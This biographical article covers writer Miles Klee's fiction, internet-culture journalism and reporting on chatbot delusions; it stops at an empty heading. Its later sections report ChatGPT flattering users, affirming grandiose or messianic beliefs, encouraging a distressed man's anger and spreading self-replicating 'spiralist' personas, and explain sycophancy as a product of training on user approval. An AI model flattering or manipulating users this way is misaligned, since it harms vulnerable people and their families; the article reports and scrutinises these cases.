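# Miles Klee: his fiction, internet-culture journalism and reporting on AI

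## How did Miles Klee come to report on AI?

Miles Klee is an American fiction writer and journalist who reports on internet culture. He has been a senior writer on the culture desk of the technology magazine WIRED since February 2026. Before that he wrote for Rolling Stone, where his 2025 stories about people who fell into delusions during long exchanges with ChatGPT reached well beyond the magazine's usual readers. He has also published three books of fiction, one co-written with Mads Gobbo.

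Klee wrote about feuding authors, political slang and message-board memes for most of a decade before he began reporting on AI. By then, ChatGPT had led to a new kind of online behaviour for him to cover.

### Fiction, essays and the Daily Dot

Klee studied at Williams College in Massachusetts with the fiction writers Jim Shepard, Andrea Barrett and Paul Park, according to his Goodreads profile. His essays, satire and stories ran in the Awl (a New York website known for essays and humour), the New York Observer, Salon, the Village Voice and Vanity Fair. His biographies list these outlets without dates, so the order of the early work is uncertain. His first novel came out in 2012, and by August 2013 he was writing for the Daily Dot, a news site about life online.

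While at the Daily Dot, Klee also wrote for Lapham's Quarterly, a magazine that approaches present-day questions through history. Its *Miles Klee* page lists five essays, on subjects such as a swindler in the Klondike gold rush, the supposed sixth sense of animals, and attempts to conquer death. The essay closest to his later work is "Alternative Histories", dated 15 July 2014 on the magazine's *Roundtable*. It appears with a 1968 photograph of the mathematician Ted Kaczynski as a young Berkeley professor. Kaczynski later became known as the Unabomber for mailing bombs in his own campaign against industrial technology.

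The essay is about American radicals who use bombs or guns and call it revolution. According to the magazine's summary, Klee argues that their visions often have little to do with reforming government and everything to do with "a maniacal will to shape another world." He reads terrorism as a novelist would, looking for its cause in an imagined world that has replaced the real one and giving less weight to grievance or policy. This reading fits Kaczynski better than it would most bombers, since he wanted to end industrial society and cared little who governed it. It would be harder to apply to a radical with one concrete demand.

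Most of what Klee wrote at the time was much lighter, and writers behaving badly were a favourite subject. Between August 2013 and October 2014, The Daily Dot ran his pieces on Stephen King fans who had reviewed the wrong book on Amazon, an independent author who asked hackers to "destroy" enemies, an academic journal devoted to Bruce Springsteen, and the suspicion that Google was faking grassroots support on YouTube.

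A good example is The Daily Dot's *Negative review sends author into 4-month-long public meltdown*, from 4 September 2014. Stephan J. Harper had used Apple's iBooks Author software to make an interactive detective story about teddy bears in Venice, and had then reviewed it glowingly in the voice of one of the bears. Michael E. Cohen's review for the Apple blog TidBITS was mostly polite but used the words "workmanlike" and "juvenile". In the comments, Harper quoted his own prose at length, demanded to know whether Cohen had read the book, and argued for four months with anyone who challenged him. Users of Reddit and writers' forums followed the dispute, as did a French newspaper. It stopped only when the publisher of TidBITS, Adam Engst, deleted a post that brought up people from Cohen's personal life and closed the thread.

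Klee built the story almost entirely from text that was already public. He picked the best lines from the thread, added Engst's closing statement, and compared Harper's boast about improved sales with the book's showing on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. He doesn't mention interviewing Harper, Cohen or Engst. His tone is gleeful, and he tells readers that for $2.99 they too could own "a delusional artist's masterpiece". He doesn't ask why a man would spend four months on such a fight, or whether the man was all right. Eleven years later, Klee reported seriously on delusion and interviewed the families of people affected by it.

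Six weeks after the teddy bear story, Klee wrote a darker piece for The Daily Dot, *Author ignites controversy by stalking negative Goodreads reviewer* (2014). The young-adult novelist Kathleen Hale had described in a Guardian essay how she monitored, stalked and finally unmasked a pseudonymous blogger who had panned her first novel. Klee called the essay "chilling". He compared the affair to Gamergate, the harassment campaign then under way in the video-game world, as another case of paranoid people trying to ruin each other's lives while claiming to defend integrity. He again started from something his subject had published, but his interest had shifted from the comedy of the quarrel to the point where the online game, in the subheading's words, "spilled into real life".

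According to The Daily Dot's *Miles Klee* page, he also edited the site's Unclick section, but the dates he started and left that job are not public. He was still publishing there on 26 May 2015 (Klee, 2015).

### MEL Magazine

Klee next worked for MEL, a men's magazine owned by Dollar Shave Club, which sells razors and toiletries by subscription. The company launched MEL on the blogging platform Medium in 2015 and gave it its own site in 2018, according to TheWrap's *MEL Magazine to Stop Publishing After Mass Layoffs*. The magazine carried no advertisements. It nominally covered grooming and lifestyle, but readers came for the culture writing. Alana Hope Levinson, its former deputy editor, explained the idea in WKAR's *'MEL,' The Men's Lifestyle Magazine, Stopped Publishing This Week* (2021), saying that at night men think about their relationships, careers and families, and hardly ever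 about their suits or their whiskey.

The date Klee joined MEL isn't public either. He joined after May 2015 and was there by Donald Trump's first term, when he wrote about Trump's new communications director. MEL introduced him on its *Miles Klee* page as the magazine's "resident tank-top dirtbag, shitposter and meme expert". A shitposter is someone who posts deliberately stupid or provocative things for fun.

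The pieces fit that description. "Welcome to the Desperate Age of Political Thirst" opens with a mock dictionary entry that defines "thirst" as a measure of "embarrassing, all-consuming horniness" rather than a need for water, and its title applies the slang to politics. In "Trump's New Comms Director Won't Answer My Twitter DMs," Klee makes a joke of his failed reporting. He sent the director private messages, got no answer, and pointed out that the official followed him on Twitter, along with nearly every other writer there. At the Daily Dot he had written about other people making a spectacle of themselves, but in this piece he included himself.

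MEL Magazine's *4chan’s ‘Doomer’ Memes Are a Strange Frontier in Online Extremism* shows what he could do with the same voice on a serious subject. He wrote it after a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. Klee had noticed that users of 4chan, an anonymous message board built around images, were inventing a whole cast of characters to rhyme with "boomer". The "30-year-old boomer" rides his lawnmower, drinks Monster Energy and fails to notice that his life is mediocre. The zoomer is a Generation Z stereotype who loves the video game Fortnite. For men in their twenties there is the cheerful bloomer, the vaguely artistic gloomer and the doomer, who has a minimum-wage job, cigarettes, a nocturnal schedule and no hope of anything better. (This doomer is unrelated to the "AI doomer", an informal label for someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity.)

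Klee argues that only the doomer resembles a real person and that the other figures are the doomer's fantasies of easier lives, so 4chan's unhappy users identify with the doomer. The doomer's despair draws on the "black pill", the belief that effort is pointless because the world is rigged against you. Posters mix their jokes about music and drugs with antisemitic tropes, panic about birth rates and the fall of the West, and curiosity about domestic terrorism. Irony lets them deny that they mean any of it. Klee writes that when this hatred is combined with the conviction that nothing matters, some reader will sooner or later wonder why he shouldn't go out and kill people.

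Klee has good evidence for the middle of this argument but little for its last step, from meme to murder. He had plainly read the memes, followed the YouTube animations and Spotify playlists, and read the comments, where he found a user rewriting a white-supremacist slogan to be about clowns. The link to murder is a hunch. He writes that he "wouldn't be shocked" if the next mass shooter thought of himself as a doomer, but he quotes no interviews with self-described doomers. His "one guy in a thousand" who takes the jokes seriously is a figure of speech. He also avoids presenting himself as an alarmed expert, saying that he is too tired to care and admitting at the end that he is "a bit of a doomer" himself.

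Klee observes in the piece that the posters blame their misery on the world or on themselves, never on the board where they spend their nights. That remark holds up better than the prediction. He was already asking how reading a lot of a certain kind of text affects a person.

MEL's finances then collapsed twice. On 24 March 2021 the magazine announced that its owner, Dollar Shave Club, was ending the relationship, and the company laid off the entire staff, according to Mediaite's *Dollar Shave Club Cuts Entire Staff of Men’s Lifestyle Website MEL* (2021). About 50 investors enquired about the magazine within a week or two. In July the media company Recurrent Ventures bought it and planned to rehire about 18 of its roughly two dozen staff, according to Axios' *MEL Magazine acquired from Dollar Shave Club by Recurrent Ventures* (2021). MediaPost's *Recurrent Ventures To Acquire And Revive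 'MEL' Magazine* named Klee among them. Recurrent wanted the magazine to earn income from advertising and from commissions on products that readers bought, which Dollar Shave Club had done without.

In July 2022 Recurrent closed *Mel* magazine and dismissed all 15 remaining staff in a video meeting, a year after telling them they would have 18 to 24 months to turn a profit. Klee wrote "lol got laid off again" in a Twitter thread quoted by TheWrap's *Entire Mel Magazine Staff Laid Off*, then joked that it was time to get into crypto. MediaPost's *'Mel' Magazine Is Resuscitated by Literally Media*, which covered a third owner's plan to bring the magazine back, put its audience at 4 million visitors a month. By then Klee had moved on. The layoff had put him back on the job market a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that timing probably did more than any plan of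 his own to make him an AI reporter.

### Rolling Stone and WIRED

Klee joined Rolling Stone at some point between July 2022 and May 2023. TriQuarterly's biography places him there but gives no date.

ChatGPT became famous in those same months. It is a chatbot, a program that replies to typed messages in conversational prose. It runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Such models "were taking the world by storm" by early 2023, according to Discover's *The Year of the AI Conversation*. Teachers were among the first to worry, because students could now generate an essay in seconds.

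Klee's story of 16 May 2023 was about Jared Mumm, a teacher at Texas A&M University–Commerce who used the wrong method to check for AI-written essays. He pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. It answered yes for many, and Mumm emailed the class to say so. When students protested that the work was their own, he reportedly replied with words to the effect that he did not grade AI "bullshit". The university held back diplomas.

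The test was worthless because ChatGPT is not a plagiarism detector. A large language model produces a plausible reply to whatever a user types, and a plausible reply to "did you write this?" is very often yes. Klee reported that with "very little prodding" the chatbot would claim to have written *Crime and Punishment*. Know Your Meme's *In Bizarre Near-Recreation Of 'South Park' Episode, College Professor Almost Flunks Class* repeated this detail. When Reddit users pasted in Mumm's own email and a passage from his dissertation, ChatGPT claimed to have written both.

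Other outlets picked up the story at once and made it slightly more dramatic. Business Insider headlined its article *A Texas professor failed more than half of his class*. Plagiarism Today's *Professor Falsely Accuses Students of ChatGPT Plagiarism* (2023) is more precise, reporting that the students received an "X", which means incomplete, and that Mumm had offered them a replacement assignment.

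This kind of story was familiar to Klee. It broke when a Twitter user who claimed to be engaged to one of the students posted a picture of the email, which drew a crowd and made somebody in authority look foolish. The Daily Dot would have run it in 2014 had ChatGPT existed. But the stakes were higher than in a squabble over teddy bears, because students could have lost their degrees. Klee would later encounter worse cases of the same mistake, in which a person asks a chatbot a question it cannot answer, gets an agreeable reply and acts on it.

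AI was then one of many topics he covered at Rolling Stone, alongside the odder parts of the internet, and it became a regular subject only in 2025. His story about people who had lost a partner or relative to spiritual fantasies fed by ChatGPT was circulating by 7 May of that year, when FlowingData shared it with its data-visualization readers in *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (2025).

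WIRED hired him the following winter. Roush (2026), in *Wired hires Klee as senior writer*, printed the memo that the magazine's executive editor, Brian Barrett, sent to staff on 28 January. Klee would start on 2 February, working from Los Angeles. Barrett wrote that what happens online affects everyday life more than ever, so covering it quickly and well was "a top priority for WIRED", and that Klee "does it better than anyone". Hiring memos routinely include such praise, so the second reason is less informative than the first, which is an argument for hiring a culture reporter. Barrett also praised Klee's eye for the "weird, unexpected, and inexplicable" parts of the internet, listed his earlier employers and mentioned his latest book, but did not mention AI.

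## What are his novel and stories about?

Klee had been publishing books of fiction for nearly fourteen years when WIRED hired him. His novel *Ivyland* came out in 2012, followed by the story collection *True False* in 2015. A second collection, *Double Black Diamond*, written with Mads Gobbo, appeared about a decade later. All three books came from small presses and tend to play grim premises for laughs.

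### Ivyland

OR Books published Klee's novel *Ivyland* on 15 March 2012, according to the publisher's page for the book. OR Books printed its titles to order and sold them directly to readers. Klee, then a copy editor, took the manuscript there himself, according to Jackson's interview with him for the website Electric Literature, *Miles Klee, Author of Ivyland*. He told her that such a small press could take a chance on an experimental first novel, which many editors at big houses would think too risky.

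The novel takes place in Ivyland, a fictional New Jersey suburb within sight of Manhattan. A drug company called Endless Nutraceuticals has bought the town, including its street names. The company sells Adderade, a stimulant soft drink that has largely replaced alcohol, and controls the anaesthetic gas for an operation that every American over five must have. The operation supposedly protects people from a virus that may not exist. The gas leaves some patients with permanent brain damage and turns others into addicts, who seek back-alley surgery for another dose.

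Klee spells the name of the gas in more than one way. In *Gone Girl v Ivyland*, Hogan (2013) suspected a copy-editing slip, then learned that Klee had varied the spelling on purpose to show how vague everyone in the town is about the drug. Reviewers also differed on what the operation is for. Hogan wrote that it prevents a viral infection, while Drew Grant of the New York Observer thought it was for a contaminant in the water.

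Most chapters of *Ivyland* have a different narrator from the one before. According to Publishers Weekly, the central characters are Aidan and Henri, two aimless friends. Pilgrims are camping on their lawn to see a tree that has looked like the Virgin Mary since lightning struck it. Aidan's older brother Cal is an astronaut on a failed moon mission, waiting to die in the ship with one colleague. DH, who is addicted to the gas, assists a renegade surgeon and roams the country in a stolen ice-cream truck with his friend Lev, whose father invented the operation. Minor characters also get chapters, including DH's mother Hecuba, an ageing bus driver, and Grady, who has brain damage from the gas and is looking for his lost ferret.

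The chapters also jump about in time, under headings such as "Thirteen Years Ago" and "Last Summer", so readers must piece the story together. For example, a man phones a radio show to say that somebody shot at the ice-cream truck he was riding in, and before long one of the shooters is narrating. Klee never fully explains why bridges keep collapsing or who is behind Endless. The limited plot centers on the gas, which affects nearly everyone, and on the two brothers. Aidan and Cal seldom mention each other, but people keep mistaking Aidan for Cal and asking why he isn't in space. In one chapter the brothers narrate the same childhood memory side by side, in two columns.

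Klee told Jackson that he had struggled to stick to a main storyline. He didn't want to write about "anything so odious as the Internet", but he realised the book could work the way people use a browser, clicking back and forth between eight open tabs. He described the dystopian novel as "where sci-fi meets satire", because the writer can imagine a future and mock the exercise at the same time. His models included George Saunders, Denis Johnson, *A Clockwork Orange* and J. G. Ballard's *The Atrocity Exhibition*. He said he leaned more towards *Brave New World*, in which a drug keeps the population content, than *1984*.

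BOMB magazine's interviewer quoted an early scene that illustrates the satire, and OR Books reprinted it in its *Latest News*. During a blackout, DH and Lev, dulled by prescription drugs, go outside and find a riot, apparently over the company's growing control over the town. DH sees from a bright new street sign that Clark Avenue is now "Bladderade Boulevard", named after the Adderade flavour that helps old people control their urine.

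The scene exaggerates very little, since companies already put their names on public places. The interviewer thought of the Indiana Pacers' basketball arena, which had just become Bankers Life Fieldhouse. Klee extends the practice to ordinary streets, which a drug company renames, and he picks an undignified product for the sign. DH allows that the sign may be a prank, since he can no longer tell a joke about Endless from something Endless would do. He is too drugged to join the riot. He decides that what is so funny is "that nothing's funny at all", and collapses in painful laughter.

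### What the reviewers said

The best-known line about the novel comes from Sam Sacks's review in the Wall Street Journal, which said that Klee "reads like J.G. Ballard zapped with a thousand volts of electricity". Klee's biography in Guernica repeats the comparison. Ballard was an English novelist who wrote about violence and breakdown in the near future. Klee had named him as an influence and writes about similar subjects, but his prose is frantic compared with Ballard's, which is famously cool. In the review, part of which appears on the OR Books website, Sacks also admired how closely Klee watched his characters, some of whom try to stay kind while others speed the decline. He called the book a stand-out among recent dystopian novels, but ended by asking whether any writer wanted to show how to rebuild civilisation.

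Other critics liked the sentences but had doubts about the book. OR Books quotes only the friendly opening of Grant's review, which describes the novel as the love child of Saunders and Philip K. Dick. Grant, who disclosed having once punched Klee in a Brooklyn bar, also complained that the main characters sounded alike and were almost pathologically unlikable. Willie Osterweil called the novel "often frustrating, occasionally brilliant" in The New Inquiry's *Beyond the Valley of 1984*. He thought Klee had failed to choose between a dystopia and an apocalypse, and between one focused story and many fragments. He also pointed out that Aidan's and DH's stories could have happened in the present. Emily M. Keeler of the Toronto Standard wanted a more inventive future and found this one largely disconnected from the real world. BOMB's interviewer, by contrast, found it too close to the real world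 to work as satire about the future.

The reviewers also disagreed about which chapters were weak. Hogan thought Grady's long monologue was wonderful, Keeler was left a little cold by it, and Osterweil found it "cringe-inducing". Osterweil praised a one-off chapter about a philosophy professor and his violent wife as an excellent short story, but Hogan thought it never got past farce. The website Bookmunch suggested that the book would have worked better as a collection of stories. That seems right, and Klee may have partly agreed, since he told Jackson that his next long project would be "a bit more recognizably a novel".

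### The Tournament of Books

*Ivyland* went out in the opening round of the 2013 Tournament of Books, an annual knockout run by the online magazine The Morning News, in which a judge reads two books and sends one through. Klee's biography at Lapham's Quarterly calls the novel a "finalist", but that meant any book in the draw of sixteen. OR Books announced the honour in December 2012, about three months before the first match, and the Los Angeles Times' *Ninth annual Tournament of Books begins today* (2013) used "finalist" for the whole field, including the place reserved for the winner of the preliminary play-off.

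Ron Hogan judged *Ivyland* against Gillian Flynn's bestselling thriller *Gone Girl* on 13 March 2013. He had grown up on dystopian satire and was a sympathetic reader. He thought both books were ridiculous in their way, but that Flynn, with only two narrators, kept firmer control and reached an ending that made sense by the book's own rules. *Ivyland* "doesn't gel in quite the same way", he wrote. He wanted the invented world to stay convincing while he was reading, even though he didn't need to believe that New Jersey could end up like this. The professor's chapter and the occult hints about the people behind Endless made it unconvincing to him.

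The result is one critic's opinion, though Hogan gave reasons that match what other reviewers had said. The match's two commentators, the novelists Kevin Guilfoile and John Warner, couldn't offer a second opinion because neither had read *Ivyland*. Warner, who felt bad about this, observed that small-press books were eliminated early year after year, "often admired, but apparently not loved". Getting into a field that included Hilary Mantel and Alice Munro was the achievement for a first novel from a press like OR.

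### True False

Klee's second book, *True False*, is a story collection, the form Bookmunch had wanted for his first. OR Books gives the publication date as 10 September 2015, when Klee was working at the Daily Dot, and counts forty-four stories in 264 pages. The stories average six pages, and some are much shorter.

The stories' premises vary widely. Publishers Weekly's *True/False* describes "A Syndicate of Angels", set in a future New York that rations electric light, where the rich throw "moth parties". In "Pythagoras Too", the Greek philosopher travels freely through time and space and is disappointed by every reality he visits. In "Love", affection is a consumer product, and rival companies race to market ways of inducing it. Lists and short exercises, such as "Varieties of Things One Rarely Bothers to Mention", appear between the longer stories. The novelist David Abrams put the book's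 first sentence, "The last known speakers of American English were garbagemen", among the best opening lines of 2015, according to OR Books' *Latest News*.

"Quick" is more domestic. It begins with a family discovering that their swimming pool is bleeding. The mother says it isn't blood, then asks what it is. "Not blood," the father agrees. The children, triplets about to start high school, must stay out of the water until the pool man inspects it. The narrator is mainly annoyed that the pool man's equipment is ruining some piano practice.

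In a later scene the mother dices onions next to a folder of death threats, which seem to come from factory workers angry about outsourcing. Her daughter Kenzie is upset that she keeps the threats. Her son Byron shouts from the bathroom that if one of these people does kill her, the family can at least prove premeditation. When Kenzie cries "Stop!", her mother forbids her to use the word. The story is funny because nobody in the house responds to danger in proportion, but Kenzie's fear is real and her mother brushes it aside.

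Klee told Electric Literature's Halimah Marcus in 2015 that he often starts from a voice, such as the hard-boiled detective's, and follows it until "a sharp left turn derails it", then tries to keep going. He was so fussy about originality that a single repeated word could ruin a page for him. When the website Full Stop asked why he was drawn to dystopia, he said "Maybe dread?" and added that the future is where everyone ends up.

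Werner (2015) gave the fullest assessment in *Fiction Review*, written for the magazine Heavy Feather Review. He argued that Klee tries out different worlds the way other writers try out voices, and that Klee's own voice persists throughout, "sometimes to a fault". He liked "Quick" and "Waiting for the Chinese" best because they have an emotional centre and are easier to follow, but considered pieces like "Ibid." and "Past Simple" mere exercises. He found the book too long and too disjointed, and advised reading it slowly with a highlighter to avoid wading through it again to find the good parts.

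OR Books' page of reviews leaves out those complaints and quotes Werner only on the density and originality of the style, so the other extracts there deserve some caution too. The Times Literary Supplement compared the stories' "icy oddness" to David Lynch's films. The website Entropy called Klee "a male Lydia Davis on a cyberpunk acid trip", after the American writer known for stories that may be only a sentence or two long. Lynch is the more useful comparison for "Quick", in which a family carries on despite something being wrong with the swimming pool.

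### Double Black Diamond

The third book came out in 2025 or very early in 2026 as the second title from Double Negative, a new press founded by Klee and Gobbo's friends Nick Greer and Ingrid Wenzler. The authors received no advance and handled much of the production themselves. Gobbo drew an illustration for each story.

Klee and Gobbo described how they wrote the stories in *Processing*, an interview for Counter Craft, a newsletter about writing. Most of the stories date from roughly 2014 to 2019, and the two lived on opposite sides of the country for the first part of that time. They would talk through a premise, then one of them would write a paragraph or a page and hand it over for the other to continue. They were writing only to entertain each other. Gobbo said that after so many revisions she could no longer tell who had written which sentence. They abandoned a story about a couple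 stuck for weeks in a traffic jam when Klee found that Julio Cortázar had already written a version they couldn't beat. About half of the finished stories had appeared in literary journals before the pair and their editors spent most of a year revising the collection, over 2024 and 2025.

Klee found two of the plots revealing, given that he and Gobbo had moved in together midway through the writing. In "Castle Doctrine" two people break into the same house at the same time, and "Glashaus" is about a dispute over who owns a semi-magical property. Other stories feature birds with office jobs, a plague of stench and cliques of murderous teenagers. The opening lines are blunt, such as "None of us had been murdered before" and "I'd asked my priest friend to get me pregnant". Klee said that he and Gobbo came up with sentences like these to hook the reader and "then we had to justify them". When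 he works alone, he tends to rewrite his first lines over and over, but few of these changed.

The design site Fonts In Use lists writers Klee and Gobbo both admire, including Donald Barthelme, Kelly Link, Steven Millhauser and George Saunders. It also traces the book's mix of danger and wonder to classic children's literature, and one of the cover's typefaces comes from *The Phantom Tollbooth*. Gobbo gave a more political explanation of the book's strangeness, telling Counter Craft that the times are bizarre, that fascism is "inherently absurd", and that people with imagination have a responsibility to describe other futures. Klee talked mostly about craft and publishing.

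He also said he was returning to "the billionth draft" of a thriller about terrorism and the art world. He had been trying to get the novel right for years, and it had become bloated. He was also publishing chapters of a loosely autobiographical serial, much of it invented, through the newsletter collective Flaming Hydra. He and Gobbo had talked about reviving a script for an animated comedy, *Red Herrings*, about a mystery bookshop in a small Oregon town where people keep getting murdered.

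## What did his reporting on chatbot delusions find, and has it held up?

Klee's best-known story about AI, "People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies", came out in Rolling Stone in May 2025. It described people who talked to ChatGPT for long stretches, came to believe they had some cosmic importance, and drifted away from their partners and families. Later evidence supports his description, but researchers still don't know how often this happens or how much of it the chatbot causes.

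### The May 2025 story

Klee started from a stranger's post, as he often had before. A teacher had written on Reddit about her partner of seven years, with whom she owned a house. He was convinced that ChatGPT "gives him the answers to the universe", according to YourTango's *People Are Developing Delusions & 'Psychosis' From Using ChatGPT*. It talked to him as if he were the next Messiah. He wanted her to use it too, and said he would probably leave her one day if she refused.

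Other Reddit users told similar stories about people close to them, and Klee interviewed several people in the same position. Tangermann summarised the accounts in *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*, writing that chatbot users insisted a sentient AI or some cosmic power had chosen them for a sacred mission. One person who had seen a chatbot's messages called them "insane" and full of "spiritual jargon".

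Klee retold the case of a woman he calls Kat in KQED's *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*, a podcast episode from later in 2025. Kat and her husband had each had children in a long previous marriage, and they agreed to base this one on facts and reason. Her husband first used the chatbot to compose messages to her. Then he began asking it philosophical questions, and he was always on his phone. Klee said that within a few weeks Kat hardly recognised her husband, who told her that he had survived several near-death experiences and could save the universe. They had separated by the time they last spoke in person. He made her turn off her phone because he thought someone was spying on him, and said he had access to secrets she wouldn't believe. She then cut off contact.

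Most of the story's evidence comes from the people left behind, who are often anonymous, with only some chat logs to check their accounts against. A wife is well placed to notice that her husband has changed, but she sees little of what he types at night and can't know whether he was already becoming ill when he turned to the chatbot. The people Klee found through Reddit had also chosen to come forward, so we can't use their number to estimate the risk to the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week that spring. The similarity between their stories is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people who post in the same place read each other's posts.

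Users have since described such episodes themselves. In OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026), Micky Small recalls going to a beach one April evening to meet the woman she believed would be her wife. ChatGPT had arranged the meeting. When she couldn't find the bench it had described, it told her the location was slightly wrong and sent her to another beach a mile away, where it kept telling her to be patient. Small's account doesn't prove Kat's, but it shows that such stories don't come only from angry or grieving relatives.

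### The flattering update

Part of the explanation is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of truth. OpenAI had made this tendency much worse shortly before Klee's story came out. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval for its own sake. It was written in response to Kashmir Hill's New York Times article about users whom ChatGPT had sent "spiraling".

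OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how. The company takes a model already trained on a large amount of text and trains it further on examples of good replies. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

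OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal and several other changes, which had each looked useful separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not catch the problem in testing. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test required for launch measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the favourable results. It released the update over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday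 they started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Besides flattering people, the withdrawn model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The timing doesn't support blaming the update for the cases in Klee's story. OpenAI withdrew it within days, and Kat's husband had changed well before then. The episode is better evidence of how chatbots come to behave this way. OpenAI rewarded its model for replies that people liked. The resulting model told people what they wanted to hear, and OpenAI released it because people liked it.

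### The death of Alex Taylor

In June 2025 Klee reported in Rolling Stone on Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man whom police had shot dead during a mental-health crisis. The New York Times had reported the death first, and Klee added what Taylor's chat transcripts showed. Al-Sibai's *ChatGPT Encouraged Man as He Swore to Kill Sam Altman* summarised Klee's findings. Most of the cases in Klee's May story lacked this kind of evidence.

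Taylor had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, and had used ChatGPT without trouble before. In early 2025 he was using it to help write a dystopian novel about AI. He dropped the novel and tried to build a "moral" AI, feeding Eastern Orthodox texts to several chatbots. A character called Juliet emerged in ChatGPT, and he came to regard her as his lover. After less than two weeks, the chatbot narrated Juliet's murder by OpenAI. Taylor believed it and wanted revenge, and the chatbot's later replies encouraged his anger. His father didn't know that he had also stopped taking his medication.

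The logs prove that the chatbot joined in with the delusion and made it more dangerous, which a relative's memory could not have established. They can't show how much the chatbot contributed compared with the missed medication. OpenAI told Rolling Stone that people were forming bonds with ChatGPT, that it could feel more personal than earlier technologies, "especially for vulnerable individuals", and that this raised the stakes. Al-Sibai called the statement "blame-dodging". It describes the risk accurately but doesn't address what the chatbot had written to Taylor.

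### Spiralism

In November 2025 Klee wrote about believers who had found each other on Reddit and the chat platform Discord. They shared mystical ideas that their chatbots kept producing, above all about spirals and recursion (a process that feeds back into itself). They had titles such as "flamekeeper" and "echo architect", according to Mindplex's *AI chatbots spark shared mystical beliefs online* (2025). One man said he walked between realms and awakened others. He had talked with many AI models and believed that he was meeting real beings. He called this "exoconsciousness", by which he meant a holy awareness that grows outside bodies.

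The groups also used words like "resonance", "lattice" and "harmonics". Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* quotes Rolling Stone's finding that these words no longer had a consistent meaning and served as "atmospheric texture".

The story's subject, and the name spiralism, came from Adele Lopez, a software engineer. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes what she found in hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts. In a typical case, a GPT-4o user reports in April 2025 that their AI has "awakened". By May the user and the AI are posting together as a "dyad", with the AI writing most of the text. Then they start a project, such as a manifesto, a new forum, a campaign for AI rights or a collection of "seeds", short prompts designed to bring out the same character in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about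 half worked. In a March 2026 follow-up, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, she estimated that about 30% of cases reached the project stage.

She found almost nothing like this before January 2025 and a sudden surge at the start of April, so she suspects an update that OpenAI released on 27 March rather than the notorious one a month later. Users credit the memory feature of 10 April, which let ChatGPT draw on their past chats, but it came slightly too late to have started the surge.

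Klee's story added interviews, including one with Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI. Hansen described how the belief takes hold, in remarks that The Week reprinted in *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*. The chatbot persuades a user that it is conscious and makes the user feel special for discovering this. The two develop a lasting relationship and work out pieces of text that reproduce the same personality when someone pastes them into another chatbot. The user then posts the text online. Hansen thought every new medium has had ideas that get people to pass them on.

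Lopez told Rolling Stone that spiralism isn't a cult, because the AIs aren't acting together and people are organising themselves around the conversations. Gizmodo and The Week still put "cult" in their headlines. Commenters on her post objected to her own word, "parasitic". One argued that users who think they are helping a suffering being are misguided altruists, not hosts to a parasite. Another asked what data supported the claim that most cases do harm. Lopez replied to the first that she had tried writing that most were harmless and found she couldn't honestly say it. Her view is a well-informed impression based on what people chose to post in public.

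She was firmer that psychosis is "the exception, not the rule" among spiralists. Readers of the May story could easily have missed this in the November one. A man who calls himself a flamekeeper and argues for AI rights on Reddit may hold a strange belief and still function day to day.

### Delusion, psychosis and religion

Klee prefers "AI delusion" to the popular term "AI psychosis". He told KQED that a psychiatrist had pointed out that the people in these stories have delusions, which may or may not be part of psychosis. Psychosis is a wider loss of contact with reality that may also involve hallucinations and disordered thinking. Klee added that the delusions were happening to people with no diagnosis of schizophrenia or anything related.

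The psychiatrist's point is good, but Klee's addition doesn't help it much, because a first episode of psychosis usually comes before any diagnosis. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *You're Not Crazy* and call it new-onset AI-associated psychosis. "Delusion" is the safer word for a reporter who can't examine anyone, but some of the people it covers are psychotic, and others may be manic. One commenter on Lopez's post had spent months with boundless energy, little appetite and grandiose ideas about a chatbot, and Lopez thought "mania" was closer to the typical case.

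Klee had several explanations for why conversations with chatbots so often turn religious. People feel intimate with the chatbot and treat it as an all-knowing authority, so they ask it about the meaning of life. Its answers are always confident, and many people want certainty from faith. It was also trained on a huge amount of religious and fringe spiritual writing, and it can keep discussing the subject for another ten hours. Religious scholars told him that chatbots engaged the same habits of mind that produced religion. People declared themselves prophets long before chatbots could affirm their claims. A Buddhist chaplain objected that a revelation from a chatbot cuts the believer off from other people, when religion is supposed to be communal.

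Some research supports part of this. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reports that Lopez produced spiralist talk in a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024. That model can't have learned it from the 2025 forums. The article also describes research by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about a model's identity pulled several models away from their usual assistant manner, while conversations about coding and writing did so far less. Nobody has explained why models from different companies produce such similar themes.

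The most disturbing case Klee described to KQED involved a man in Missouri. His wife contacted Klee to say that talking to ChatGPT had convinced her husband that an approaching storm was the apocalypse. He drove off to save people he knew. Searchers found his car months later but never found him.

Klee also criticised the audience for such stories. He thought people who shared videos of a woman whose chatbots called her "the Oracle" enjoyed feeling superior to her, much as viewers of cult documentaries do. Eleven years earlier, he had invited Daily Dot readers to enjoy an author's public meltdown in a similar way.

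### What the companies said

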